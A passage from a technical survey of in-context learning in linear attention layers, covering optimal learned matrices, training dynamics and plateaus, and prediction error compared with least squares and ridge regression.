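Mahankali and colleagues proved in 2023, by a change of variables, that the best layer under this prior takes a gradient step preconditioned by $\Lambda^{-1}$. Rescaling the inputs to have covariance $I$ also makes the task vectors isotropic, which reduces the problem to the isotropic case. Every direction then contributes equally to the label, and the layer shrinks them all by the same factor. Ahn and colleagues make the same point, noting that the trade-off with statistical robustness vanishes for this prior.

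Which prior is more natural depends on why the variances are unequal. Changing an input's units changes its weight by the inverse factor, as $C = \Lambda^{-1}$ describes. Under this prior, for the two lengths in millimetres and centimetres, with variances of 100 and 1 and 100 noiseless examples per prompt, the learned matrix retains 97 per cent of both weights. Under an isotropic prior on the recorded units, it would retain 98 per cent of the first weight and only half of the second. The isotropic prior assumes that a millimetre of the first length matters about as much as a centimetre of the second, so the second length contributes little to a typical label.

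Li and colleagues compared the formula with trained layers in 2024, using 20 features, several noise levels and several task covariances. The layers' errors matched the predicted curves. But they trained each model from 20 or more starting points and reported the best result, so the experiment confirms where the minimum is but doesn't show how reliably training reaches it. They also proved that a layer of H3, a state-space model that mixes tokens by convolution and gating, can reach the same minimum loss as linear attention when the examples are drawn independently. H3 can also weight examples by position, and it did better than linear attention when the task vector drifted during the prompt.

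### Matrices of limited rank

In the standard design an attention head compares tokens through key and query vectors that are usually much shorter than the tokens. If these vectors have length $r$, the matrix $A$ has rank at most $r$ and cannot store a full inverse. Li and colleagues worked out what it should store instead. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\Lambda^{1/2}C\Lambda^{1/2}$, which measure how much label variance each direction accounts for. The best symmetric matrix of rank $r$ keeps the first $r$ directions, and its loss is

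$$\operatorname{Var}(y) - \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{N\mu_i^2}{(N+1)\mu_i + \operatorname{Var}(y)} .$$

For $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ with an isotropic prior and 20 examples, the two terms of the sum are 3.60 and 0.77. A rank-one layer therefore has an error of 1.40, compared with 0.635 at full rank. This is worse than the error with the single step size, which partly recovers the second weight.

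With more features, the error added by limiting the rank depends on how unequal their task variances are. Li and colleagues trained layers on 20 isotropic features whose task variances were proportional to $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/20$. For prompts of 40 examples, the formula gives errors of 0.75, 0.48, 0.37 and 0.29 of the label variance at ranks 1, 5, 10 and 20. Halving the rank from 20 to 10 raises the error by about a quarter. The trained layers also matched these predicted curves.

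The same reasoning applies to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to otherwise fixed weights. Li and colleagues pretrained a layer on isotropic tasks and then moved to tasks whose variance halved from each feature to the next. Under the new prior, the first three features account for nearly 90 per cent of the label variance. A low-rank addition can therefore achieve most of the possible improvement by correcting a few entries of $A$.

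### Examples that resemble the query

The derivation assumed that the examples are independent of the query. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for items similar to the query and puts them in the prompt, so the assumption fails by design. Li and colleagues model this with isotropic inputs of variance 1. Given the query, each example is drawn as $x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha x_{\text{query}}, (1-\alpha^2) I)$, where $\alpha$ sets the similarity. For large $d$ and $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, the best matrix is approximately

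$$A \approx \frac{N}{\kappa N + d + \sigma^2}\, I, \qquad \kappa = \alpha^2 d + 1 .$$

In the error formula, $\kappa N$ replaces $N$ throughout. With 20 features and a modest similarity of $\alpha = 0.2$, $\kappa$ is 1.8, so 20 retrieved examples reduce the error as much as 36 independent ones. Without noise, the error falls from about half of the label variance to 0.36 of it.

For long prompts, $A$ approaches $I/\kappa$, even though the inputs have covariance $I$ over all prompts. This is because the examples in any one prompt are stretched towards its query. Along the query's direction, their mean square is $1 - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2\lVert x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2$, which is close to $\kappa$, and the prediction depends on $S$ only through $x_{\text{query}}^\top A S w$. The layer therefore stores the inverse of the inputs' variance along the query's direction, where it has to predict, rather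 than the inverse of their covariance over all prompts.

Li and colleagues also consider inputs aligned with the task vector, $x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha w, I)$. They reason that a prompt about countries is likely to contain "France" and unlikely to contain "Helium". The gain here is larger. Without noise, their approximate error formula gives $N$ aligned examples the same error as $\kappa^2 N$ independent ones, so the 20 examples above are equivalent to about 65. They suggest that these results may explain why language models need only a handful of examples, while regression needs about as many examples as there are features. Both settings are models of the data, though, and the paper does not measure $\alpha$ for real prompts.

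### Nonlinear targets

Mahankali and colleagues studied pretraining with labels from nonlinear functions. They assume isotropic Gaussian inputs and a random target function $f$ whose distribution stays the same when $f$ is negated or its inputs are rotated. Neural networks of any depth meet this condition if the weights in their first and last layers are independent Gaussians. Under these assumptions, the best layer still computes one plain gradient step for linear regression, and only the step size depends on the family of functions.

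The proof uses symmetry. The formula for $A$ still holds if $w$ stands for the best linear predictor given the prompt, so $A$ depends on the same two averages as before. Rotating all the inputs leaves both averages unchanged. A matrix that no rotation changes must be a multiple of the identity, so both averages are multiples of the identity, and so is $A$.

This theorem describes the form of the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that it predicts well. The squared labels discussed earlier satisfy the assumptions once they are given a random sign, but their best step size is zero, so the layer always predicts zero. When a target has a linear part, the nonlinear remainder adds scatter to $b$ and reduces the step size, much as noise does. Comparing this theorem with their result for unequal variances, Mahankali and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the inputs shapes the learned algorithm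 more than the distribution of the labels does. That holds for rotation-invariant families, but a prior with unequal task variances changes the preconditioner even though it changes only the labels.

### Tasks centred away from zero

All the priors above are symmetric around zero. Real tasks are likely to have something in common, and the simplest way to represent that is a prior with mean $m \neq 0$. A good learner would then start from $m$ and use the examples to correct it:

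$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\left(m - A\,(Sm - b)\right).$$

This is a preconditioned gradient step from $m$ instead of from zero. The linear attention layer can compute all of it except the first guess $m^\top x_{\text{query}}$. If the cross term $p$ is $-\alpha m$, the layer replaces $b$ by $b - Sm$, which is what $b$ would be if the labels were the residuals $y_i - m^\top x_i$. The layer can't produce the first guess, which depends on the query but not on the examples, because every term it produces contains a product with the examples and the query's label slot holds a zero.

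*In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) adds a linear feed-forward layer after the attention, so that the combined block can take its gradient step from the prior mean. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change. They filled the query's label slot with $u^\top x_{\text{query}}$, where $u$ is one additional trainable vector. In their experiments with 10 features and 10 examples, the attention layer with this change matched the gradient step from the prior mean.

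They also tried giving the unmodified layer more heads. They proved that more than $d + 1$ heads bring no further benefit, and even with $d + 1$, the layer still fell short of the gradient step by a gap proportional to $\lVert m\rVert^2$. A construction with $d+1$ heads explains this gap. One head computes the correction, and the other $d$ together multiply $m^\top x_{\text{query}}$ by the average of the squared features in the prompt. For isotropic inputs of variance 1, this average is close to 1, so the product approximates the missing guess. But the average varies between prompts with variance $2/(Nd)$, which adds an error of $2\lVert m\rVert^2/(Nd)$.

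For $N = d = 10$ and $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 10$, that adds 0.2 to the error of 5.24 that a gradient step from $m$ would leave. A single head with zero cross terms does far worse, with an error of 8.5. The formula gives this value with $C = I + mm^\top$, and it still applies because the derivation of $A$ used only the average of $ww^\top$.

Xie and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that for infinitely long prompts and a nonzero prior mean, the loss of the unmodified layer has no non-trivial stationary point (no useful setting of the weights where the gradient is zero). This conflicts with the formulas above. In that limit $S$ is the identity and $b$ equals $w$, so a layer with $A = I$ predicts every noiseless label exactly, whatever the prior mean. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. The gap they measured is real but comes from short prompts.

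Finally, they tested the idea of a first guess on two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models rated the similarity of sentence pairs after seeing 10 rated examples, and their errors fell when the prompt also contained guesses from a small separate model. This is weak evidence that the models take a gradient step internally, because the guesses carry information about the answers and would help any method that used them.

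## How gradient training finds the matrix

Training changes $A = \alpha K^\top$ only by adjusting the number $\alpha$ and the $d \times d$ block $K$. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient training still reaches the best $A$ if the weights start at suitable values. The equations in their proof for how the weights change also show which features the layer learns first.

### Convex in the matrix, but not in the weights

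The prediction is linear in $A$, so the squared error is convex in $A$ and every local minimum is global. When $A$ is a product of weights, the error is no longer convex in those weights. For example, with one feature, $A = \alpha k$. Suppose the best value of $A$ is 1. Then $\alpha = k = 1$ and $\alpha = k = -1$ both minimize the loss, but the loss is higher at their midpoint, $\alpha = k = 0$, where the layer always predicts zero. A convex function can't be higher between two minima than at the minima.

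Training also gets stuck if it starts at the halfway point, where both weights are zero. Changing only one weight leaves their product at zero, so the gradient is zero. The point is a saddle, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

For the general case, Zhang and colleagues stack $K$, $\alpha$ and the cross terms into one vector $u$ with $(d+1)^2$ entries. The prediction is then a quadratic form $u^\top H u$, where the matrix $H$ depends only on the prompt and has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The loss is a degree-four polynomial in the weights, and gradient descent on such a function can fail to reach a global minimum.

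### Why training does not get stuck

The proof follows *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Let $A_*$ be the best matrix for noiseless labels and $\tau^2 = 1$. If the cross terms start at zero they stay there, and the remaining weights obey

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \alpha\, G, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \operatorname{tr}(K^\top G), \qquad G = \Lambda^2 - \alpha A_*^{-1}\Lambda K \Lambda .$$

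The matrix $G$ measures how far the product $\alpha K$ is from its target $A_*$, and it is zero exactly when the two are equal. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both change slowly when they are near zero.

The equations imply that $\alpha^2 - \lVert K\rVert_F^2$ never changes during training, where $\lVert K\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $K$. Zhang and colleagues start with $\alpha = s$ and $K = sK_0$, where $K_0$ is a positive semidefinite matrix whose squared entries sum to 1. This makes $\alpha^2$ and $\lVert K\rVert_F^2$ equal at the start, so they stay equal throughout training.

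The last step is to show that the weights stay away from the saddle. If the starting scale satisfies $s^2 < 2a_{\min}/\sqrt d$, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A_*$, the layer starts with a slightly lower loss than one that always predicts zero. If $\alpha$ ever reached zero, the layer would predict zero and its loss would have risen. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so $\alpha$ stays positive. The same comparison gives a positive lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ that holds at all times.

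With this bound, Zhang and colleagues prove a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality* along the path of training:

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,(L - L_{\min}), \qquad \mu = \frac{2\,\alpha_{\min}^2}{\operatorname{tr}(A_*\Lambda^{-1})\,\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^{-1})},$$

where $L$ is half the population loss. In words, the gradient can be small only if the loss is already close to its minimum. A convex bowl with positive curvature in every direction has this property, but a function can have it without being convex. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so the gap to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$.

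The weights therefore converge to a global minimum. Infinitely many pairs of $\alpha$ and $K$ have the product $A_*$, and the conservation law implies that training reaches the one with $\alpha^2 = \lVert A_*\rVert_F$.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns the population loss, so it assumes infinitely many pretraining prompts. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and continuous-time training. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the result holds for finite step sizes and more general starting points.

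Without the condition on the starting weights, training can fail. With one feature, suppose the weights start equal in size but opposite in sign, so that $k = -\alpha$. The equations preserve this relation, and both weights shrink towards zero. Training then converges to the saddle and the layer learns nothing. This case is exceptional, since the slightest imbalance eventually lets the weights escape, but a general theorem has to deal with it. Requiring $K_0$ to be positive semidefinite rules it out. Drawing a random matrix $M$ and rescaling $MM^\top$ gives a random start that satisfies the condition, though practitioners don't usually initialise attention weights this way.

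### High-variance features come first

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and $K$ starts diagonal. Then it stays diagonal, and each entry follows

$$\frac{dk_j}{dt} = \alpha\,\lambda_j^2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha k_j}{a_j}\right),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the feature's variance and $a_j$ is the corresponding entry of $A_*$. The fraction $\alpha k_j/a_j$ is the share of the final value that the layer has learned so far. Early in training this share is small, so $k_j$ grows at a speed proportional to the squared variance. One factor of $\lambda_j$ comes from $b$, where the feature's signal is about $\lambda_j w_j$. The other comes from the query, because errors along a high-variance feature cost more.

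Take the earlier example with $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and 20 examples per prompt, where $A_* = \operatorname{diag}(0.225, 0.769)$. Start from $\alpha = 0.01$ and $K = 0.0071\,I$, which is balanced. Solving the equations approximately gives:

| Time | First feature learned | Second feature learned | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | under 0.1% | 4.9 |
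| 0.25 | 50% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 6% | 1.3 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 2.8 | 100% | 90% | 0.64 |

The loss barely moves at first, drops suddenly as the layer learns the first feature, then declines slowly as it learns the second. At time 0.4 the matrix is roughly $\operatorname{diag}(0.22, 0.05)$. If training stopped there, the layer would barely use the second feature, even though the second entry should end up larger than the first.

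The loss plateaus at first because training adjusts $A$ through a product. If training adjusted $A$ directly from zero, the loss would fall at once, and each entry would approach its target at the rate $\lambda_j^2/a_j$. The rates here are 71 and 1.3, so the second feature would still lag far behind. For long prompts, $a_j$ is close to $1/\lambda_j$, so the rate is close to $\lambda_j^3$. For the two lengths recorded in millimetres and centimetres, with variances of 100 and 1, the rates would differ by a factor of a million under an isotropic task prior.

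The example also shows that the convergence bound is loose. Here $\mu$ is about 0.0001, which guarantees only that the gap shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 units of time, but the layer learns 90 per cent of both entries in about three units. The bound is loose because it uses $\alpha_{\min}$, about 0.007, for the whole of training, while $\alpha$ grows to 0.9.

### One sudden drop or several

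Zhang and colleagues proved which solution training converges to. Two years later, Zhang (a different first author), Singh and colleagues (2025) described how the weights change throughout training in layers with several heads. Their paper, *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compares the layer with the key and query matrices merged into one, as above, to the same layer with the two kept separate, as in real transformers. Merging is common in theoretical work, and the analysis in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) relies on it.

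With merged matrices and zero cross terms, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose input is the matrix $b\,x_{\text{query}}^\top$. The only stationary prediction rules are the optimal one and always predicting zero, so when training starts from small weights, the loss has one plateau followed by one sudden drop. For starting weights of scale $s$, the plateau lasts about $\ln(1/s)/\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert_F$, which grows only slowly as $s$ shrinks. Adding heads changes little because, from small starting weights, they all learn nearly the same matrix up to scale.

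For isotropic inputs of variance 1, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the equations exactly in the limit of small starting weights. The learned matrix is $c(t)\,I$, with

$$c(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\,t}}{\left(1+\frac{d+1}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt d\,t}-1\right)+\sqrt d/s^2}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. For 4 features, 31 examples and $s = 0.01$, it takes 1.9 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value and only another 1.1 to reach nine tenths. Starting a hundred times smaller delays the rise by 2.3 units but doesn't change its steepness.

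Separate key and query matrices change the path considerably. In the simplest case each head has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and a value weight $v_i$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_i v_i\,(b^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

The layer has $2^d$ stationary prediction rules, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ that it might have learned. Training from small weights visits $d+1$ of these rules. It starts with no eigenvectors learned, then learns them one at a time in decreasing order of eigenvalue, with one head growing each time. The loss falls in $d$ steps separated by plateaus.

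In simulations with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples, the plateaus matched the predicted losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, which precede a final value of 0.14. The formula for these values is the same one that Li and colleagues found for the best matrix of limited rank, so the $m$-th drop brings the loss to the lowest value possible at rank $m$. If training stops there, the layer approximately performs *principal component regression*, a linear fit that uses only the $m$ directions of highest variance.

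The plateaus are also longer. Once a head has lined up with an eigenvector, its value weight obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{a}\,v^5,$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue and $a$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $A_*$. The growth term is $v^2$ because each of the three factors grows in proportion to the product of the other two. Escaping from a small start takes about $1/(\lambda^2 v(0))$ instead of a logarithm. For the two-feature example, with one head lined up with each feature and all weights starting at 0.01, the layer learns the first feature after about 6 units of time and the second after about 100. The merged layer was halfway there at 0.25 and 1.6.

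This scalar equation assumes a particular form for the weights, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues motivate by analysing the early growth and check in simulations. The equation is a good approximation, but they do not prove that it holds for every initialization. The timing of the later drops in loss also varies between random initializations, because it depends on how much the next head has already grown.

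In practice, a head has several key and query vectors that share one value weight. Once the first pair has raised that weight, the other pairs in the head grow faster, so their plateaus are short or absent. With 8 features, training had eight clear plateaus with rank-1 heads, four with rank-2 heads and two with rank-4 heads. The same effect occurs in the merged layer, where learning the first feature raises $\alpha$, which speeds up learning of the second.

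Larger starting weights shorten all the plateaus, and if the weights are large enough, the loss decays from the beginning. Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulations with the softmax restored, where the loss dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate ones.

They also relaxed the assumption that all prompts have the same length. If training scores the prediction at every position of the prompt, as language models do, the average of $1/N$ over those positions replaces $1/N$ in the formula for $A_*$. Training on prompts of up to 31 examples then gives the same matrix as training on prompts with a fixed length of about 8, which shrinks the matrix more than a fixed length of 31 would.

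### Training on few tasks

A layer trained on infinitely many prompts cannot memorise them. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study training on a finite number $T$ of prompts, each with its own task vector. They fix the value matrix at the identity and train only the merged key-query matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights, so the loss is convex and the training equations have an exact solution for any training set. Along each eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The drawback is that this simplification removes the saddle at zero and the plateau it causes.

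The model does capture memorisation. With 10 features, the layer has 110 trainable weights that matter. When Bai and Huang trained it on 10 prompts of 100 examples each, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. So with few training tasks, longer training can make in-context learning worse, which can't happen under the population loss.

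Training on fewer prompts also slows convergence. For isotropic inputs and infinitely many prompts, all directions in the space of matrices converge at the same rate. With $T < d^2$ prompts and no penalty on large weights, at least $d^2 - T$ directions have no effect on the training loss, so training never corrects errors along them. At $T = d^2$, the smallest eigenvalue in the paper's simulations was about $10^{-7}$, so convergence along the corresponding direction is extremely slow. Even at $T = 4d^2$, the slowest direction converges at a ninth of the speed of the fastest, according to the random-matrix formula the paper uses.

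In simulations from *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, training separate matrices gave a lower error on new tasks than training a merged one when there were fewer than $d^2$ prompts. With many prompts, both versions reached a similar diagonal matrix.

Repeating one task during training has a different effect from training on few tasks. Zhang, Singh and colleagues gave a share of the prompts the same task vector and drew a new one for each of the others. The task prior is then no longer symmetric around zero, so the cross terms do not stay at zero, and the layer partly memorises the repeated task. The training loss right after the first drop was lower when a larger share of the prompts used the repeated task.

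In larger models, varied tasks can shorten the plateau. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model's training loss fell sooner when it trained on linear, sparse and nonlinear functions together than when it trained on any one alone. The plateau formula for the merged linear layer does not explain this. For isotropic inputs and a task covariance $C$, the plateau lasts about $\ln(1/s)/\lVert C\rVert_F$, so spreading the same total task variance over more directions makes $\lVert C\rVert_F$ smaller and the plateau longer.

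## Prediction error with a finite prompt, compared with least squares and ridge regression

Suppose training has found the best $A$ for prompts of $N$ examples. On a new task with $M$ examples, the layer still makes errors because the examples are few and $A$ is fixed. Least squares and ridge regression can use the same $M$ examples, so comparing their errors with the layer's shows how much accuracy the layer loses by using a stored matrix instead of inverting one computed from the prompt.

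### Three parts of the error

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proved an exact formula for the error. They pretrain the layer on noiseless linear tasks with $\tau^2 = 1$, but the test labels may depend on the inputs in almost any way, provided the inputs are still Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$. Let $w_* = \Lambda^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]$ be the weights of the best linear predictor for the test task, and let $\Sigma_{xy}$ be the covariance matrix of the vector $yx$. With $B = \Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) I$, the expected squared error is

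$$\min_v \mathbb{E}(v^\top x - y)^2 \;+\; \frac1M \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{xy}A\Lambda A) \;+\; \frac{1}{N^2}\, w_*^\top BA\Lambda AB\, w_* .$$

The minimum at the front is the lowest error any linear predictor can achieve. The $1/M$ term is sampling error. The layer's implied weights are $Ab$, and $b$ is an average of $M$ independent copies of $yx$, so $b$ has covariance $\Sigma_{xy}/M$.

The term with $1/N^2$ is bias. Averaged over prompts, the implied weights are $A\Lambda w_*$ instead of $w_*$. Since $A^{-1} = \Lambda + B/N$, the missing part is

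$$(I - A\Lambda)\,w_* = \frac1N AB\, w_* .$$

The shrinkage is therefore of order $1/N$ and contributes a term of order $1/N^2$ to the squared error. Sampling error has a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt M$ and contributes a term of order $1/M$. A longer test prompt reduces the sampling error but not the bias from shrinkage, because $A$ does not depend on $M$.

The earlier example with $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4,1)$, $w = (1,1)$ and pretraining prompts of 20 examples had an error of 0.635 at $M = 20$, with 0.541 from sampling and 0.094 from bias. At $M = 200$, the sampling error falls to 0.054 and the total to 0.148. As $M$ grows without limit, the total approaches the bias of 0.094. Pretraining on prompts of 200 examples would reduce the bias to 0.0013.

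Nonlinear labels can increase the sampling error considerably. With one feature of variance 1, the label $y = x^3$, and $N = M = 20$, the best linear predictor is $3x$, and its error is 6. Sampling adds 4.0 and bias adds 0.07. If the label were exactly $3x$, the bias would be the same but sampling would add only 0.74. The nonlinear remainder $x^3 - 3x$ adds more scatter to $b$ than ordinary noise of the same variance would, because it is largest for the inputs with the most weight in $b$.

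For noiseless linear tasks drawn from the pretraining prior, Zhang and colleagues turn the formula into a guarantee. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of $\Lambda$, the average error is at most $\eta_0 + \epsilon$ whenever

$$M \ge \frac{(d+1)\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{\epsilon}, \qquad \eta_0 = \frac{(1 + 2d + d^2\kappa)\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N^2}.$$

In the two-feature example, $\eta_0$ is 0.26, nearly three times the true bias. The bound is looser when the variances are very unequal, because $d^2\kappa$ bounds every direction's contribution by that of the worst direction.

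The bias from feature $j$ also falls as $1/N^2$ only once $N$ is well above $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_j$. For the two lengths recorded in millimetres and centimetres, this ratio is 101 for the second length. Under the isotropic prior, doubling $N$ from 100 to 200 reduces that length's bias by a factor of 2.2, not 4. When many features have low variance, there are always some for which $N$ is not yet well above this ratio, so the total bias can fall much more slowly than $1/N^2$.

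### Dividing by the right number of examples

The formula assumes that the layer divides its sum over examples by $M$, the number of examples in the prompt. If it still divides by $N$, all its predictions are too large by a factor of $M/N$, which grows with the length of the prompt.

Consider an example with 5 isotropic features of variance 1, $N = 40$, noise variance 0.1 and tasks whose $\lVert w\rVert^2$ averages 1. At $M = 40$, the layer's *excess error* (its expected squared error beyond the noise variance) is 0.14. At $M = 100$, it is 0.07 if the layer divides by 100, but 1.62 if it still divides by 40, which is worse than always predicting zero. If the divisor stays at 40, the error is lowest at about $M = 43$.

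*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this calculation. The linear attention model, trained on prompts of 40 examples with a fixed factor of 1/40, got worse on prompts with more than 40 examples. Softmax models kept improving up to 100 examples, the longest prompts tested, because the softmax adjusts its divisor to the prompt. The paper treats this as an advantage of softmax over linear attention, but a linear layer that divided by the actual number of examples would not have this problem.

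Deeper models have a similar problem. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) analyses models that solve a system of equations in repeated steps. The step size they need changes with the prompt length unless attention is normalised. Performance stayed stable across prompt lengths when the models used normalised attention.

### The error of a single gradient step

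For isotropic inputs, the layer takes a plain gradient step with step size $\eta$, and the error formula becomes short enough to use by hand. Duraisamy (2024), in *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent*, derived it without any unspecified constants. For inputs of variance 1, a fixed task vector $w$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

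$$\lVert w\rVert^2\left[(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{d+1}{M}\right] + \sigma^2\left[1 + \eta^2\,\frac dM\right].$$

The term $(1-\eta)^2$ is the bias from moving only part of the way to $w$. The terms with $1/M$ are sampling error, partly from the scatter of the inputs and partly from noise in the labels. The remaining $\sigma^2$ is the unpredictable noise in the query's label. The formula also holds for a step from nonzero starting weights if $\lVert w\rVert$ is replaced by the distance from those weights to $w$.

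A larger step reduces the bias and increases the sampling error. The best compromise is

$$\eta = \frac{M}{M + d + 1 + d\,\sigma^2/\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

and the excess error is then $(1-\eta)\lVert w\rVert^2$. A tuned step that covers 60 per cent of the distance to $w$ therefore leaves 40 per cent of the signal's variance as error.

This step size is the learned matrix in another notation. For isotropic inputs of variance 1, the earlier formula for $A$ reduces to

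$$A = \frac{N}{N + d + 1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\, I .$$

A typical task vector has $\lVert w\rVert^2 = d\tau^2$, which makes the two expressions equal when $M = N$. Duraisamy tunes the step to one task of known size, whereas pretraining tunes it to the average task.

The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives the same error. Without noise, let $c = N/(N+d+1)$ be the layer's step size. Their sampling and bias terms are

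$$c^2\,\frac{d+1}{M}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c^2\left(\frac{d+1}{N}\right)^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

At $M = N$ they add up to

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\,\frac{d+1}{N+d+1},$$

which is also what the tuned step leaves in Duraisamy's formula. If the test prompt is longer, the two terms are equal at $M = N^2/(d+1)$. For 40 features and pretraining prompts of 60 examples, that is about 88 examples. Beyond this point, most of the error is bias, so additional examples help little.

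### Against least squares

Least squares has no step size to tune, and its error depends on whether the examples outnumber the features. If $M > d+1$, the solution is unique and the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{M-d-1}\right).$$

If $M < d-1$, the problem is *overparametrised*: there are more weights than examples, and many weight vectors fit the prompt exactly. The usual choice is the shortest one, and its error is

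$$\lVert w\rVert^2\left(1 - \frac Md\right) + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{M}{d-M-1}\right).$$

(Duraisamy's text swaps the labels "over-parametrized" and "under-parametrized", but the formulas are correct.)

The table compares the methods for 40 isotropic features with as much noise as signal, $\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$. The entries are total errors, including the noise variance, so none can be below 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 2. The last column shows tuned ridge regression, the best possible predictor when the direction of $w$ is random. Its values come from a standard formula for large random matrices, which is accurate to about two decimals here.

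| Examples | Least squares | Step of size 1 | Tuned step | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.55 | 5.05 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 38 | 39.05 | 3.13 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| 60 | 3.11 | 2.35 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 160 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 400 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

At 60 examples, the tuned step has much lower prediction error than least squares, even though only least squares inverts the prompt's own covariance. Least squares matches the step of size 1 at 81 examples and the tuned step at about 160, four times the number of features. For long prompts, the excess error of least squares is roughly $d\sigma^2/M$, while that of the tuned step is about $(d\sigma^2 + (d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2)/M$. The extra term comes from the scatter from the other features, which least squares avoids.

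The enormous error at 38 examples comes from amplified noise. When $M$ is close to $d$, the sample covariance $S$ usually has some eigenvalues near zero, so the prompt's inputs barely vary in those directions. In a direction where the sample variance is $s$, least squares divides by $s$, and the noise in its estimate has variance $\sigma^2/(Ms)$. For $s = 0.01$, this variance is 100 times that in a direction with sample variance 1. The expected error is infinite at 39, 40 and 41 examples and falls on both sides. Statisticians call this rise and second fall *double descent*.

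A gradient step multiplies by $S$, whereas least squares divides by it, so the noise in the same direction has variance $\eta^2\sigma^2 s/M$, which is tiny when $s$ is small. The step's prediction error therefore has no peak. Ridge regression also avoids the peak, because its penalty keeps the divisor away from zero.

The least-squares error peaks only when the labels are noisy. Without noise, it falls linearly from $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to zero as $M$ rises to $d$ and then stays at zero, while the tuned step still has an error of 0.41 at 60 examples. Whether a stored matrix beats least squares on a short prompt therefore depends on the noise as well as the number of examples.

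Tuning the step requires the ratio of noise to signal, which practitioners rarely know. Duraisamy suggests $\eta = M/(M+d+1)$, the best step for noiseless labels. At 60 examples this gives an error of 1.64, compared with 1.57 for the fully tuned step and 2.35 for a step of size 1. A linear attention layer pretrained on noiseless labels and tested on noisy ones has the same error of 1.64. Most of the improvement over a step of size 1 comes from shrinking the step to account for the scatter of the inputs, so getting the noise level wrong raises the error only slightly in this case.

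### How much the error varies

A low average can still conceal large errors on some queries. For a step of size 1, Duraisamy calculates the variance of the squared error on a single random query:

$$\begin{aligned}
V ={}& \sigma^4\left(2 + \frac{4d}{M} + \frac{2d^2+6d}{M^2} + \frac{6d^2+12d}{M^3}\right)\\
&+ \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\left(\frac{4d+4}{M} + \frac{4d^2+16d+12}{M^2} + \frac{12d^2+60d+72}{M^3}\right)\\
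&+ \lVert w\rVert^4\left(\frac{2d^2+10d+20}{M^2} + \frac{6d^2+48d+90}{M^3}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The calculation is long because $V$ involves the square of a squared error, and each error already contains products of inputs. The noiseless part alone requires averages of products of eight Gaussian variables. *Chebyshev's inequality*, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives a bound on the squared error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

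$$\frac{(d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2 + (d+M)\sigma^2}{M} + \sqrt{\frac V\delta}.$$

For 40 features, 60 examples and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the squared error has mean 2.35 and standard deviation 3.4. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 17.5. The squared error stays below about 9 in 95 per cent of cases, so the bound is nearly twice as high as necessary.

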